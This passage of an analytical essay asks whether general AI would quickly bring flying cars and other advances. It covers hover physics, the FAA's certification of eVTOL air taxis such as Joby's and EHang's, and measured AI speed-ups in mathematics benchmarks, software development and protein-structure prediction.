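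Hall's argument about energy is the most original part of the book. He estimates that the energy available to people had grown by about 7% a year since the first steam engines, with about three points from population growth, two from better efficiency and two from higher use per person. In the United States, use per person stopped growing in the 1970s. Had it kept growing at 2% a year, each American would now use nearly three times as much energy. Hall also reviewed old science-fiction predictions and found that most of the failed ones needed a lot of energy, while computing and communications, which need little, advanced as much as predicted or more.

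Hall is very optimistic about technology, but his explanation gives reason to doubt that general AI would deliver flying cars quickly. If regulators, courts and public attitudes stopped them, a better design would face the same obstacles.

### How much regulation and lawsuits explain

In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits over small aircraft more than 18 years old, which tested part of Hall's explanation. Cessna, which had blamed lawsuits when it stopped making small piston aircraft in 1986, started making them again. But even in 2007, the best year since, American companies shipped only about 3,300 aircraft, less than a fifth of the 1978 figure. Most of the original fall in shipments had also happened by 1983, during a deep recession with very high interest rates and expensive fuel. Lawsuits probably made the industry's collapse worse and longer, but they can't have caused all of it.

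The effect of regulation is harder to test, because nearly every rich country regulates aircraft in a similar way. The closest thing to an experiment is a class of tiny aircraft that the FAA has barely regulated since 1982. A single-seat powered aircraft that weighs less than 254 pounds (115 kilograms) needs no design approval, and its pilot needs no licence. Pivotal, a Californian company, sells an electric one that takes off vertically, for about $190,000, with a range of roughly 20 miles. Few people use such aircraft for transport. This is some evidence against Hall, but not strong evidence, because the same rules forbid flying over towns or at night, and the weight limit rules out a second seat.

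Rules that the FAA finalized in 2025 provide a better test of whether certification was the main obstacle to private flying cars. They let manufacturers sell more kinds of light aircraft, including some that take off vertically, by declaring for themselves that the aircraft meet industry standards. If certification was the main obstacle, there should be many more flying cars on sale in ten years.

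The main rival explanation is that flying is difficult and dangerous for ordinary people. An American needs at least 40 hours of training for a private pilot's licence, and most need more. Only about one American in 400 is an active pilot. Small aircraft in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 hours of flight. At 240 kilometres per hour, that is one per 24 million kilometres, whereas American roads have about one death per 130 million kilometres driven. Small aircraft are therefore at least five times as dangerous for the same distance. If a hundred million commuters flew for half an hour a day, 250 days a year, there would be 125,000 fatal accidents a year at the present rate, compared with about 40,000 deaths a year on American roads now.

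Hall's defenders could reply that engineers would have made small aircraft much safer if they had been free to experiment. That is plausible for electronics, since builders of home-made aircraft often got modern cockpit displays before owners of certified aircraft. However, home-made aircraft have more fatal accidents per flight hour than certified ones, even though few rules restrict their design.

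New York once had a service similar to an air taxi. Helicopters carried passengers between the roof of the Pan Am Building in Manhattan and the airports for a few years in the 1960s, and again in 1977. In May 1977, the landing gear of a parked helicopter collapsed while its rotor was still turning. The blades killed four people on the roof, and a piece that fell to the street killed a passer-by. The service had certified aircraft and paying passengers, but it never reopened because that one accident was enough to make a rooftop landing site unacceptable.

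### The power needed to hover

Physics is another rival to Hall's explanation, because an aircraft that can land in a driveway has to hover, and hovering takes a lot of power. A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air downwards. If *v* is the speed of the air as it passes through the rotor, the air ends up moving at 2*v* further down. The thrust is the mass of air that passes each second times its final speed, or 2 × air density × rotor area × *v*². The power is the thrust times *v*. Eliminating *v* gives:

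Ideal power = thrust^1.5 / √(2 × air density × rotor area)

The Robinson R44, a popular four-seat helicopter, weighs up to 1,134 kilograms at take-off and has a rotor 10.06 metres across. Hovering at that weight takes a thrust of about 11,120 newtons. The rotor sweeps 79 square metres, and air at sea level has a density of 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre, so an ideal rotor would need 84 kilowatts to hover. A real rotor also loses energy to drag on its blades, and the tail rotor needs power too, so the R44 probably needs nearer 130 kilowatts. Its engine may deliver up to 183 kilowatts for take-off, which leaves a margin for climbing.

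A rotor 10 metres across won't fit in most driveways. The table shows what happens if smaller rotors lift the same weight.

| Rotors | Total area | Ideal power | Speed of the air well below the rotors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 10 metres across (R44) | 79 m² | 84 kW | 15 metres per second |
| Six, 3 metres across | 42 m² | 115 kW | 21 metres per second |
| Six, 2 metres across | 19 m² | 173 kW | 31 metres per second |
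| Six, 1 metre across | 4.7 m² | 345 kW | 62 metres per second |

Six one-metre rotors would just about fit on a vehicle the size of a car, but they would need four times the power of the helicopter and blow air downward at more than 220 kilometres per hour, the speed of a severe hurricane. No design can avoid this without reducing the weight or increasing the rotor area. An AI could look for a lighter structure or for rotors that fold out, but the driveway limits how far they can unfold.

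Batteries make the problem worse because a good pack stores only about 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, while aviation fuel delivers around 3 even after the engine's losses. An electric aircraft of the R44's weight with 300 kilograms of batteries, or 60 kilowatt-hours, could hover for 28 minutes with the large rotor, but for less than 15 with six two-metre rotors and 30% of the power lost. Another 300 kilograms of batteries would double the energy but also raise the power needed by 42%, so the hovering time would rise by only about 40%.

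Designers reduce the power needed by adding wings. An aircraft of the same weight that flies at 60 metres per second on a wing with ten times as much lift as drag needs about 67 kilowatts, or 83 after propeller losses. The same batteries would then last 43 minutes and take it 155 kilometres, less whatever it needs for take-off, landing and a safety reserve. Many air taxis therefore rise on rotors, switch to wings within a minute or two and hover as little as possible. This switch, called the transition, is one of the hardest parts of the flight to get right, because the rotors and the wing share the load in proportions that change every second.

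A commuter who flew 60 kilometres each way, with two minutes of hovering per flight, would use about 63 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs less than $10 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The price of energy therefore can't be what keeps a rich enthusiast from commuting by air. But the average American uses around 240 kilowatt-hours a day for all purposes, counting fuel as well as electricity, so if everyone commuted this way, energy use would rise by roughly a quarter. Stagnant energy supply, which Hall emphasizes, explains very little about why flying cars are rare, though it could matter if they became common.

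### Noise and places to land

Rotor noise rises steeply with the speed of the blade tips, and small rotors have to push air down faster, which usually requires faster tips or more blades. Electric motors help because each can drive its own rotor directly at a moderate speed. Joby Aviation, a Californian company, reported in 2022 that NASA's microphones had measured about 45 decibels, quieter than normal conversation, as its aircraft passed 500 metres overhead.

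Quiet aircraft may still annoy people if there are enough of them. Increasing traffic from ten flights a day to a thousand multiplies the sound energy by a hundred, which raises the average noise level as much as making each of the ten flights 20 decibels louder. A general AI could well design a quieter rotor, but traffic on the scale of a road network would offset much of the noise reduction.

Air taxis would also run short of landing sites. If each landing, unloading and take-off occupies a pad for four minutes, one pad can handle 15 flights an hour, or 60 people at four passengers per flight. One motorway lane carries about 2,000 cars an hour. Even if each car carried only its driver, matching that lane would take about 33 pads, plus space to park and charge the aircraft. Air taxis can serve airports and a few business districts, but they can't easily replace cars in a large city.

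### How the FAA approves an aircraft

Air taxi companies have chosen a market where passengers don't need to know how to fly, because professional pilots do it, and where using a few fixed sites reduces the problem of space. Their aircraft still need type certification, which Joby describes to its investors as a five-stage process.

| Stage | What happens | Joby's position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
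| 1. Certification basis | The FAA and the company settle which safety rules apply | Complete |
| 2. Means of compliance | They agree which tests and analyses will count as proof | Complete |
| 3. Certification plans | The company sets out how it will test each system | Complete |
| 4. Testing and analysis | The company tests parts and systems, and the FAA reviews the results | 83% done by the company's count on its side, 78% on the FAA's |
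| 5. Show and verify | FAA pilots fly aircraft that match the approved design | Some tests done, FAA flight tests still ahead |

The first stage took work because Joby's aircraft didn't fit an existing category. It carries a pilot and four passengers, takes off on six rotors like a helicopter and then tilts them forward to cruise like an aeroplane. The FAA therefore used a customized set of rules for what it calls powered-lift aircraft, according to Gulf News' *Joby, Archer ramp up air taxi certification, production drive*. The second stage matters because a rule may say only that the aircraft must survive a certain failure, without saying how to prove it. Once the FAA has agreed on a means of compliance, the company knows which test results the regulator will accept as proof.

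The first three stages are mostly writing and negotiating, and general AI could have made them much faster, but Joby has already finished them. Its remaining work is largely physical, which is roughly what the slow view predicts for a project near completion.

The percentages for stage four come from Asianet Newsable and describe Joby's position on 30 October 2026. They are poor guides to the date of approval. The FAA's share rose by 18 points in the last quarter of 2025, which Joby Aviation's *Joby Reports Fourth Quarter 2025 Financial Results* (2026) described as a record. By the end of February, the FAA's share was 73% and Joby's was 80%, according to Barchart's *As Joby Aviation Approaches FAA Certification, Should You Buy the eVTOL Stock*. Over the next eight months, the FAA's share rose by only five points and Joby's by three. The FAA's remaining 22 points would take less than four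 months at the record pace and almost three years at the recent one. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the FAA may accept many reports at once and the hardest items often come last.

### Why 2026 became 2027

Air taxi companies have been moving their dates for years. Uber's air taxi division expected to start in 2023, and Joby, which bought the division in 2021, aimed for 2024. Manufacturers then moved to 2025 and 2026, but nobody bought a ticket in 2026 and no eVTOL has FAA type certification, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026). (AIN is the trade publication Aviation International News.)

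Joby Aviation's latest delay to its first passenger flights, from 2026 to 2027, emerged within a few months. In November 2025, the company's *Joby Begins Power-On Testing of First Conforming Aircraft* (2025) said it expected flight testing for the final stage of certification to begin in 2026. MarketBeat's *Joby Aviation Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* reports that in May 2026 its founder, JoeBen Bevirt, told investors the company had "two shots on goal" for passenger flights that year, one in Dubai and one under an American pilot programme. In July, Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year-End* reported that the company was still on schedule, with "a finite amount of work" left before flight tests that count towards certification. By early November, Joby and its rival Archer Aviation were both pointing to 2027, although AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights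 to 2027* (2026) notes that Joby's regulatory filing for the same quarter still gave 2026 as the target for its first passengers.

The pilot programme, created after an executive order of June 2025, lets companies fly real missions before their aircraft have type certification. The first flights, in July 2026, carried a pig heart from Virginia to Maryland in an electric aeroplane from Beta Technologies that needs a runway. Beta also has a version that takes off vertically, but according to AIN the company is certifying the runway version first.

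Archer's delay comes from testing. Its aircraft, Midnight, had not yet made the transition from hovering to winged flight with a pilot aboard, something Joby's aircraft did in April 2025. In November the FAA gave Archer a certificate to show Midnight to prospective customers, but only for take-offs and landings on runways. After making the transition, Midnight must fly 50 hours of tests before Archer can ask for a certificate that covers vertical take-offs and landings. Ryan (2026) points out in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* that even this certificate would be only a limited authorization.

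Joby's delay is due to both the company and the FAA. Joby has not finished its flight tests of the aircraft it built for certification, and it expects to do so in the first half of 2027. The FAA plans to train its pilots on the aircraft in the same period, and it won't let Joby carry paying passengers under the pilot programme until those pilots have started the official flight tests. A year earlier, according to TipRanks' *Joby Aviation’s Earnings Call*, Joby worried that a US government shutdown would keep FAA pilots away, but it expected no immediate delay. Joby didn't mention a shutdown when it explained the delay in November.

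The regulator's clearest delays came earlier. In 2022 the FAA decided to treat eVTOLs as powered-lift aircraft, after companies had spent years planning to certify them as small aeroplanes, and it published rules for training their pilots only in October 2024. This probably made a good deal of extra work for the companies. But two years after those rules appeared, neither company had an aircraft ready to certify, so the wait for rules may not have delayed them much.

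Official flight tests usually take six to 18 months, Joby's chief policy officer told investors. If they started in July 2027, they would end between January 2028 and January 2029. Joby hopes to shorten the tests by flying several aircraft at once, the same remedy as running experiments in parallel. It has 17 aircraft in production, which will be enough to do so.

### Whether another country removes the limit

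A company can avoid a slow regulator by starting in another country. The Chinese company EHang makes the EH216-S, a two-seat aircraft with 16 rotors and no pilot on board. China's aviation authority approved the design in 2023 and later granted the production, airworthiness and operating certificates. China still doesn't have air taxis, so design approval is not the main obstacle.

EHang has run trial flights rather than a regular paid service. In March 2026, EHang (2026) expected commercial operations to start that month. In June, it described its operations as internal trials and said it was working with the aviation authority on further safety requirements before it could sell tickets to the public. The authority had issued its training requirements for the ground crews of such aircraft only in May. At the end of June, a piloted light aircraft unrelated to EHang crashed elsewhere in China.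 The crash made regulators more cautious, and they delayed EHang's approval in the city of Hefei; in August the company withdrew its revenue forecast for the year, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻, 2026). *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026) reports that EHang had completed more than 5,000 flights in Hefei by September. In late November, *EHang Aktie*, a German article for investors, still described regular paid service as delayed.

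EHang's publicity describes the EH216-S as "now commercially operated" in China (*EH216-S Completes Central Asia’s First Pilotless Human-Carrying eVTOL Flight*, 2026). Two weeks later, the company told investors that approval in Hefei was late. The investor call is better evidence than the publicity.

The same release does show how fast a willing government can move. Kazakhstan set its first rules for eVTOLs in June 2026, and two months later its transport minister flew over the capital in an EH216-S. But these were demonstration flights, and the next step will be tourist flights of five to 30 minutes. EHang has also offered other regulators a package of its certification evidence and experience, which it hopes will cut the usual process from years to months. Reusing evidence makes sense, since a rotor that passed a test in China doesn't need to repeat it in Sri Lanka, the first country to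 join. But a regulator that accepts the package also accepts the Chinese authority's judgement about how much testing was enough.

The United Arab Emirates is a cleaner comparison because it is considering the same aircraft as the FAA. Dubai gave Joby exclusive rights to run air taxis for six years and planned for them to start in 2026. Joby has finished its first landing site there, next to the international airport. Despite the government's support, passenger flights have not started on time. The Emirates' regulator had expected to complete certification by the end of September, but in mid-October its officials were still in California going through the requirements with Joby and Archer, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE flying taxis* (2026). Joby will also need an operating certificate.

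Another country can shorten the approval of a design, as China did, or make rules within months, as Kazakhstan did, but it can't finish Joby's flight tests. The regulator's caution can also move to a later step, as it did in China. EHang's design approval covers a small aircraft for short trips, and the authority now has to decide whether the public may ride in it every day. An accident in a different kind of aircraft delayed that decision, and a general AI could not have prevented the delay by improving the EH216-S.

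### What AI could add

General AI could help with aircraft design immediately. Engineers already understand airflow and structures well enough to simulate much of an aircraft, and small test models are cheap to build, so a team with abundant AI could try many more shapes. Better batteries would help more than better shapes, because battery weight affects the rest of the design. AI may find promising battery materials, but researchers would still have to charge and discharge the cells many times to see how they age.

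Paperwork is a large part of certification. A company has to connect each rule to a requirement, each requirement to a part of the design, and each part to a test report. An AI could write and cross-check these documents in hours, and if the FAA used one too, it could review them almost as fast. This could save a new company years in the first three stages and part of the fourth. It would save Joby less, since official flight tests still come afterwards. A sensible team would also use the AI to look for faults before those tests, because a design change during them can mean repeating some of the work.

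The largest change would be to remove the pilot. Joby's first service will have a commercial pilot in one of the aircraft's five seats. Without the pilot, the company could sell all five seats and save the pilot's wages. The change would be far greater for private owners, because they would need no flight training and the aircraft could probably avoid many of the mistakes that kill amateur pilots. Of the proposed reasons for the absence of flying cars, the skill needed to fly them is the one AI could most directly remove.

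Autonomous flight has progressed faster than some people in the industry expected. In late 2025 Bevirt said that a future without pilots was "approaching more rapidly than I expected even six months ago", according to AllMind's *Q3 2025 Joby Aviation Inc Earnings Call*. Joby's software had by then flown 7,000 miles autonomously, 24/7 Wall St. (2025) reports. In 2026 the company flew a converted Cessna cargo aeroplane across the United States and back, with an operator monitoring the flights from the ground. A safety pilot sat in the cockpit but, by Joby's account, never touched the controls on the eastbound crossing. However, the aeroplane used runways, and a long cruise between airports is easier than landing among buildings in gusty wind.

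Many pilotless aircraft flying in the same city would also need a way to avoid each other. Human air traffic controllers talk to pilots by radio and can handle only a limited number at once. *Joby and Air Space Intelligence Partner to Prepare U.S. Airspace* describes a plan to use AI to predict congestion and coordinate flights in advance. The two companies expected first results from live exercises by the end of 2026. As with self-driving cars, the hardest period may be when some aircraft follow the software and others have human pilots.

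### Why software that learns is hard to certify

Counting flights is a slow way for a regulator to learn how often a pilotless aircraft will crash. If an aircraft flies *n* hours without an accident, and accidents happen at a constant average rate, the regulator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. EHang says its EH216 series has made nearly 100,000 safe flights, which would be about 16,700 hours if each lasted ten minutes. Even with no accidents, that record would show only that the aircraft crashes less than once in about 5,600 hours, while small aircraft with human pilots have a fatal accident about once in 100,000 hours.

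The next table shows how long a fleet of 1,000 identical aircraft would need to fly without an accident to demonstrate different levels of safety, if each aircraft flew 1,000 hours a year.

| Accident rate to demonstrate | Hours without an accident | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | About 4 months |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 30 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 3,000 years |

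The last row is the level that regulators apply to catastrophic failures of systems in large airliners. Regulators judge whether a system meets it by examining how engineers designed the system, since test flights can't demonstrate it. For critical software, engineers write down the program's requirements, trace each piece of code to one of them, and test every branch of the code. If each part does what it should and the parts fail independently, engineers can calculate that a combined failure is extremely unlikely.

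A neural network doesn't fit this method. Training it on examples produces millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement such as "keep 50 metres from buildings". Running every line of the code in a test reveals almost nothing, because the network's behaviour depends on those numbers. The network may also respond badly to situations unlike its training examples, such as low sun on a wet landing pad, and nobody can list all such situations in advance.

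Software that keeps learning in service raises a further difficulty. The FAA approves a particular design, and after a week of flying the software would no longer match it. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety therefore distinguishes systems that learn before approval and then stay fixed from systems that keep changing. Freezing the network solves this difficulty but not the first. Each improvement may also need a new approval, and evidence from earlier flights may no longer count in full.

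One promising way round this is to let a learned system fly the aircraft while a much simpler program, certified in the usual way, monitors it and takes over if the aircraft approaches a safety limit. PACMAN, the control system for the DIII-D tokamak, similarly checks AI commands against safety limits. The approach works well when a simple safe action exists. A tokamak can shut down and a car can pull over, but an aircraft with a few minutes of battery left still has to reach a safe place to land.

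General AI might also avoid the problem by writing ordinary software. The AI would do the learning beforehand and turn what it learned into explicit rules, with requirements, tests and perhaps mathematical proofs, so the program on board wouldn't have to learn anything. EHang's approval suggests that regulators will accept pilotless flight when the behaviour is predictable enough, since EHang says the flights in its Hong Kong trial follow pre-programmed routes. Seeing and avoiding a bird, a crane or a drone is much harder to reduce to explicit rules, and it is unclear how far even a very capable AI could get.

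Cargo aircraft may provide the flying hours. In August 2026 the helicopter company Bristow flew one of Elroy Air's autonomous freight aircraft in Louisiana. These were the first flights in the American pilot programme with nobody on board. A fleet of such aircraft could reach the 300,000 hours in the table's first row without putting passengers at risk, though people on the ground would still face some risk.

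## Where AI has already sped up work: mathematics, software and biology

If slow tests matter as much as Kelly and Amodei think, AI should so far have changed the fields with quick tests the most. A computer can sometimes check a mathematical proof in minutes, while a regulator may need years of flights to learn how often a pilotless aircraft crashes. Researchers have tried to measure AI's effects in mathematics, software and biology, so we can roughly check the prediction in these fields.

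### Problems with known answers

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test AI models. Mathematicians wrote the problems for it, and each has a definite answer that a program can check. Problems in the hardest group, Tier 4, can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The best model scored 6.25% on the tier the day Epoch AI announced it, according to Manifold's prediction market question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

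| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini (high) | 6.25% | Original |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The jump between March and June is partly due to corrections to the benchmark. In June, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven more, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If all 19 faults had made the grader reject right answers, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the original set. The improvement is still very large. On the corrected problems alone, GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*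 (2026), and Astra missed only one. Astra then solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 original problems that Epoch AI used for testing. This could have given its models an unfair advantage. But in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on the problems OpenAI could see and 55% on the ones it couldn't, so there is no sign that access helped.

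### Why quick checks matter

Quick checking helps mathematics both when a company trains a model and when someone uses it. Reinforcement learning, the training method behind the tokamak controllers, needs a score for every attempt. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains that mathematical answers are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes. A developer can score a huge number of attempts without waiting for a person or a machine.

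Someone who uses the finished model can then let it try again and again and keep whatever passes the check. If a fraction *q* of attempts succeeds and the attempts run one after another, a success takes on average:

Average time = (thinking time + checking time) / *q*

The table uses an illustrative three hours of thinking per attempt.

| Time for one check | One attempt in 10 succeeds | The same, with instant thinking | One attempt in 2 succeeds |
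|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 hours | 10 minutes | 6 hours |
| 1 week | 71 days | 70 days | 14 days |
| 1 year | 10 years | 10 years | 2 years |

Faster thinking greatly speeds up the work in the first row but barely speeds up the other two. Better guesses help equally in every row, so an AI with good judgement could still save years in a field with slow tests. Running attempts in parallel would also help, but that is much easier with proofs than with tokamaks.

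### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

An unsolved problem has no known answer for a program to check a result against, so someone has to check the whole argument. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, claiming progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its strongest chatbot service (International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). That is claimed progress on about one problem in eleven, if OpenAI counted problems the same way both times.

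Mathematicians have not yet verified most of this work. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but the International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

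About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Lean should in principle make checking easy for research too, but translating a proof into it can be a big project. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's 18-page proof about distances between points that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet translated.

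A Lean proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Mint, the solution took 88 hours, and formalizing and verifying it took another 17. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code did not match the written argument. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The 88 hours may also leave out earlier human work, since two mathematicians allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies.

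If the 42% rate also holds for the 372 problems, about 216 of them lack a Lean proof. If an expert needs two weeks to check each one, a single mathematician would need more than eight years, but 216 working in parallel could finish in two weeks. The delay therefore depends on how many people know each problem well enough to check its proof and are willing to help. Bad writing makes checking harder. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who said that, as a journal editor, he would have put one of the papers "straight into the bin".

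Epoch AI has also tested public models on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them as significant and difficult, and a solution counts only if it passes Lean's checks. With one attempt and a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. Further attempts brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. That is cheap by the standards of academic research, but Astra left 63 of the 68 problems unsolved.

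AI can now solve hard mathematical problems in hours or days, so checking and understanding the solutions has become a larger share of the work. But better AI could speed up the checking too, because writing clearer proofs and translating them into Lean are also cognitive tasks.

### Software that developers write but don't release

In software, too, AI has sped up one stage much more than later ones. The best measurement comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that edit code while the developer watches; and agents that finish a task alone.

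Programmers group their changes into commits, submit them to colleagues for review in a pull request, and eventually publish a numbered version called a release. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool.

| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
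| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

In software, commits rose by 180% but releases rose by only 30%. Software development involves no construction or materials testing, so bottlenecks can occur even without physical constraints like these.

In this observational study, Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one who never did, and compared their output before and after the adoption date. They took the non-adopter's figures from a year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-adopters may have been using AI privately. They also required both developers to be active on the matching date, since people tend to try new tools when they are busy anyway. The same method showed very small effects for two tools that don't use AI, which suggests that the matching worked reasonably well.

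The estimate for releases is less certain than the one for commits. The method needs a baseline, so it excludes anyone who published no release in the 11 weeks before adoption. For GitHub's own autonomous agent, 7,335 of 57,377 developers remained. The data also cover only public projects, not software that companies write for themselves. Earlier findings on the benefits of agents conflict, and in one randomized trial agents made experienced developers 19% slower.

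The economists also estimated how well extra code can replace human effort at the next stage. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is 0 if the two inputs can't replace each other at all and 1 in the Cobb–Douglas formula. The earlier formula for complementary inputs, in which output could never exceed 2, has an elasticity of 0.5. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for software. If *x* is the amount of code, *z* is the human effort at the next stage, and both have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), output becomes:

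*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*x*³ + 0.5/*z*³)^(1/3)

Ten times as much code then raises output by 26%, and a thousand times as much raises it no further. This ceiling is much lower than in the earlier example, but it holds only while human effort stays fixed.

That condition limits what we can infer from the study about general AI. The scarce input is the work of reviewing code, deciding what to build and preparing releases, and nearly all of it is cognitive. An AI that could do this work as well as a skilled person would raise *z* along with *x*. The study is therefore good evidence that bottlenecks limit the gains from partial automation, but much weaker evidence that those bottlenecks would remain with general AI.

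People's time and attention may be a more lasting limit on software. More new apps have been released since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of four large marketplaces. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. Either way, people don't spend more hours on their phones just because software gets cheaper to write.

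AI research is largely software work, and it has bottlenecks too. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked when AI progress would start to accelerate without any growth in staff or computing. They measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They calculated that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% and has been rising. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and more ideas can't fully replace it. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might become much better at optimizing AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. In that case, a sudden acceleration inside AI companies might do little to help someone design a fusion reactor wall.

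### Protein shapes and fifty years of measurements

Biology provides the best example of AI replacing physical experiments. A protein is a chain of small molecules, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. To measure that shape, scientists often grow a crystal of the protein and fire X-rays at it, which can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the shapes in a long-running contest about as accurately as experiments could measure them. The organizers had used proteins whose measured shapes were not yet public, so the model couldn't have looked up the answers. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as experimenters had measured in half a century. The work earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

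AlphaFold supports the fast view because it learned enough from old experiments to make many new ones unnecessary. Kelly may still be right that nobody can deduce all the missing knowledge from existing data, but in this case the data contained far more than biologists had extracted.

However, AlphaFold looks fast partly because other people had already spent decades collecting those data. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured protein structures, opened in 1971 with seven and held about 170,000 when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure, those would have cost about $17 billion. The measurements were in a standard form and free for anyone to use, whereas fusion researchers have scattered archives and hardly any data on steel exposed to fusion neutrons.

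It is less clear how much of that waiting was necessary. Ahdritz and colleagues rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as an open program called OpenFold and trained it on small samples. They found that about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual set, gave nearly the same accuracy. The archive reached that size in the 1990s, so perhaps a better mind could have solved the problem then. But DeepMind's engineers designed the method with the full archive available, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have invented it with less. The method also relied on large collections of protein sequences, which biologists gathered mostly after 2000.

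AlphaFold also sped up only one step of drug development. Predicting a protein's shape can help a chemist choose which molecules to try as a drug, but a company still has to test the drug in people, and the trials usually take years.

### Novices in a laboratory

A randomized trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, tested whether AI helps people do hands-on laboratory work, in order to learn whether chatbots make biological misuse easier. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of standard laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, while the other could use only the internet.

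Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. For example, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, although chance could explain that gap.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. The result does make a very large benefit unlikely for the people and models tested. Handling cells takes practice, and written advice may be a poor substitute for it.

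The trial can't show how much AI helps experts, who already have the manual skill and may mainly want better ideas or quicker analysis. It also can't show what later models could do, and models have improved a lot since mid-2025. A more capable model might watch through a camera and correct mistakes as they happen, or control a robot that does the manual work itself. Fusion and aircraft companies employ trained welders and technicians, so how much AI helps experts matters much more to them than how much it helps novices.

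### Which fields speed up first

The strongest predictor of whether AI speeds up a field early seems to be a quick, inexpensive test that closely matches the field's real goal. Mathematics comes closest to having one, since a correct proof is most of what a mathematician wants. Software also has quick tests, but a program can pass them all and still be one nobody wants to use. An aircraft simulation is quick to run, but its value depends on how well it predicts real flight.

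Good existing data can make up for slow tests. Measuring a protein's structure is slow, but AlphaFold succeeded because thousands of laboratories had already recorded the structures they measured in the same format. Data are more useful when they include failures as well as successes, and tokamak records are weakest in this respect.

Mistakes also have to be easy to correct. OpenAI could withdraw three wrong manuscripts within a day at almost no cost, and a programmer can undo a bad commit in seconds. A fusion company can't undo a badly designed vacuum vessel once it is built, so it has good reason to check the design slowly even if an AI produced it quickly.

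The last predictor is how much of the remaining work AI can also do. Autocomplete helped people type code but left the later stages to them, and it raised releases by only 10%. The later agents took on more of the stages. A modest improvement to the last step of a process can be worth more than a huge improvement to the first.

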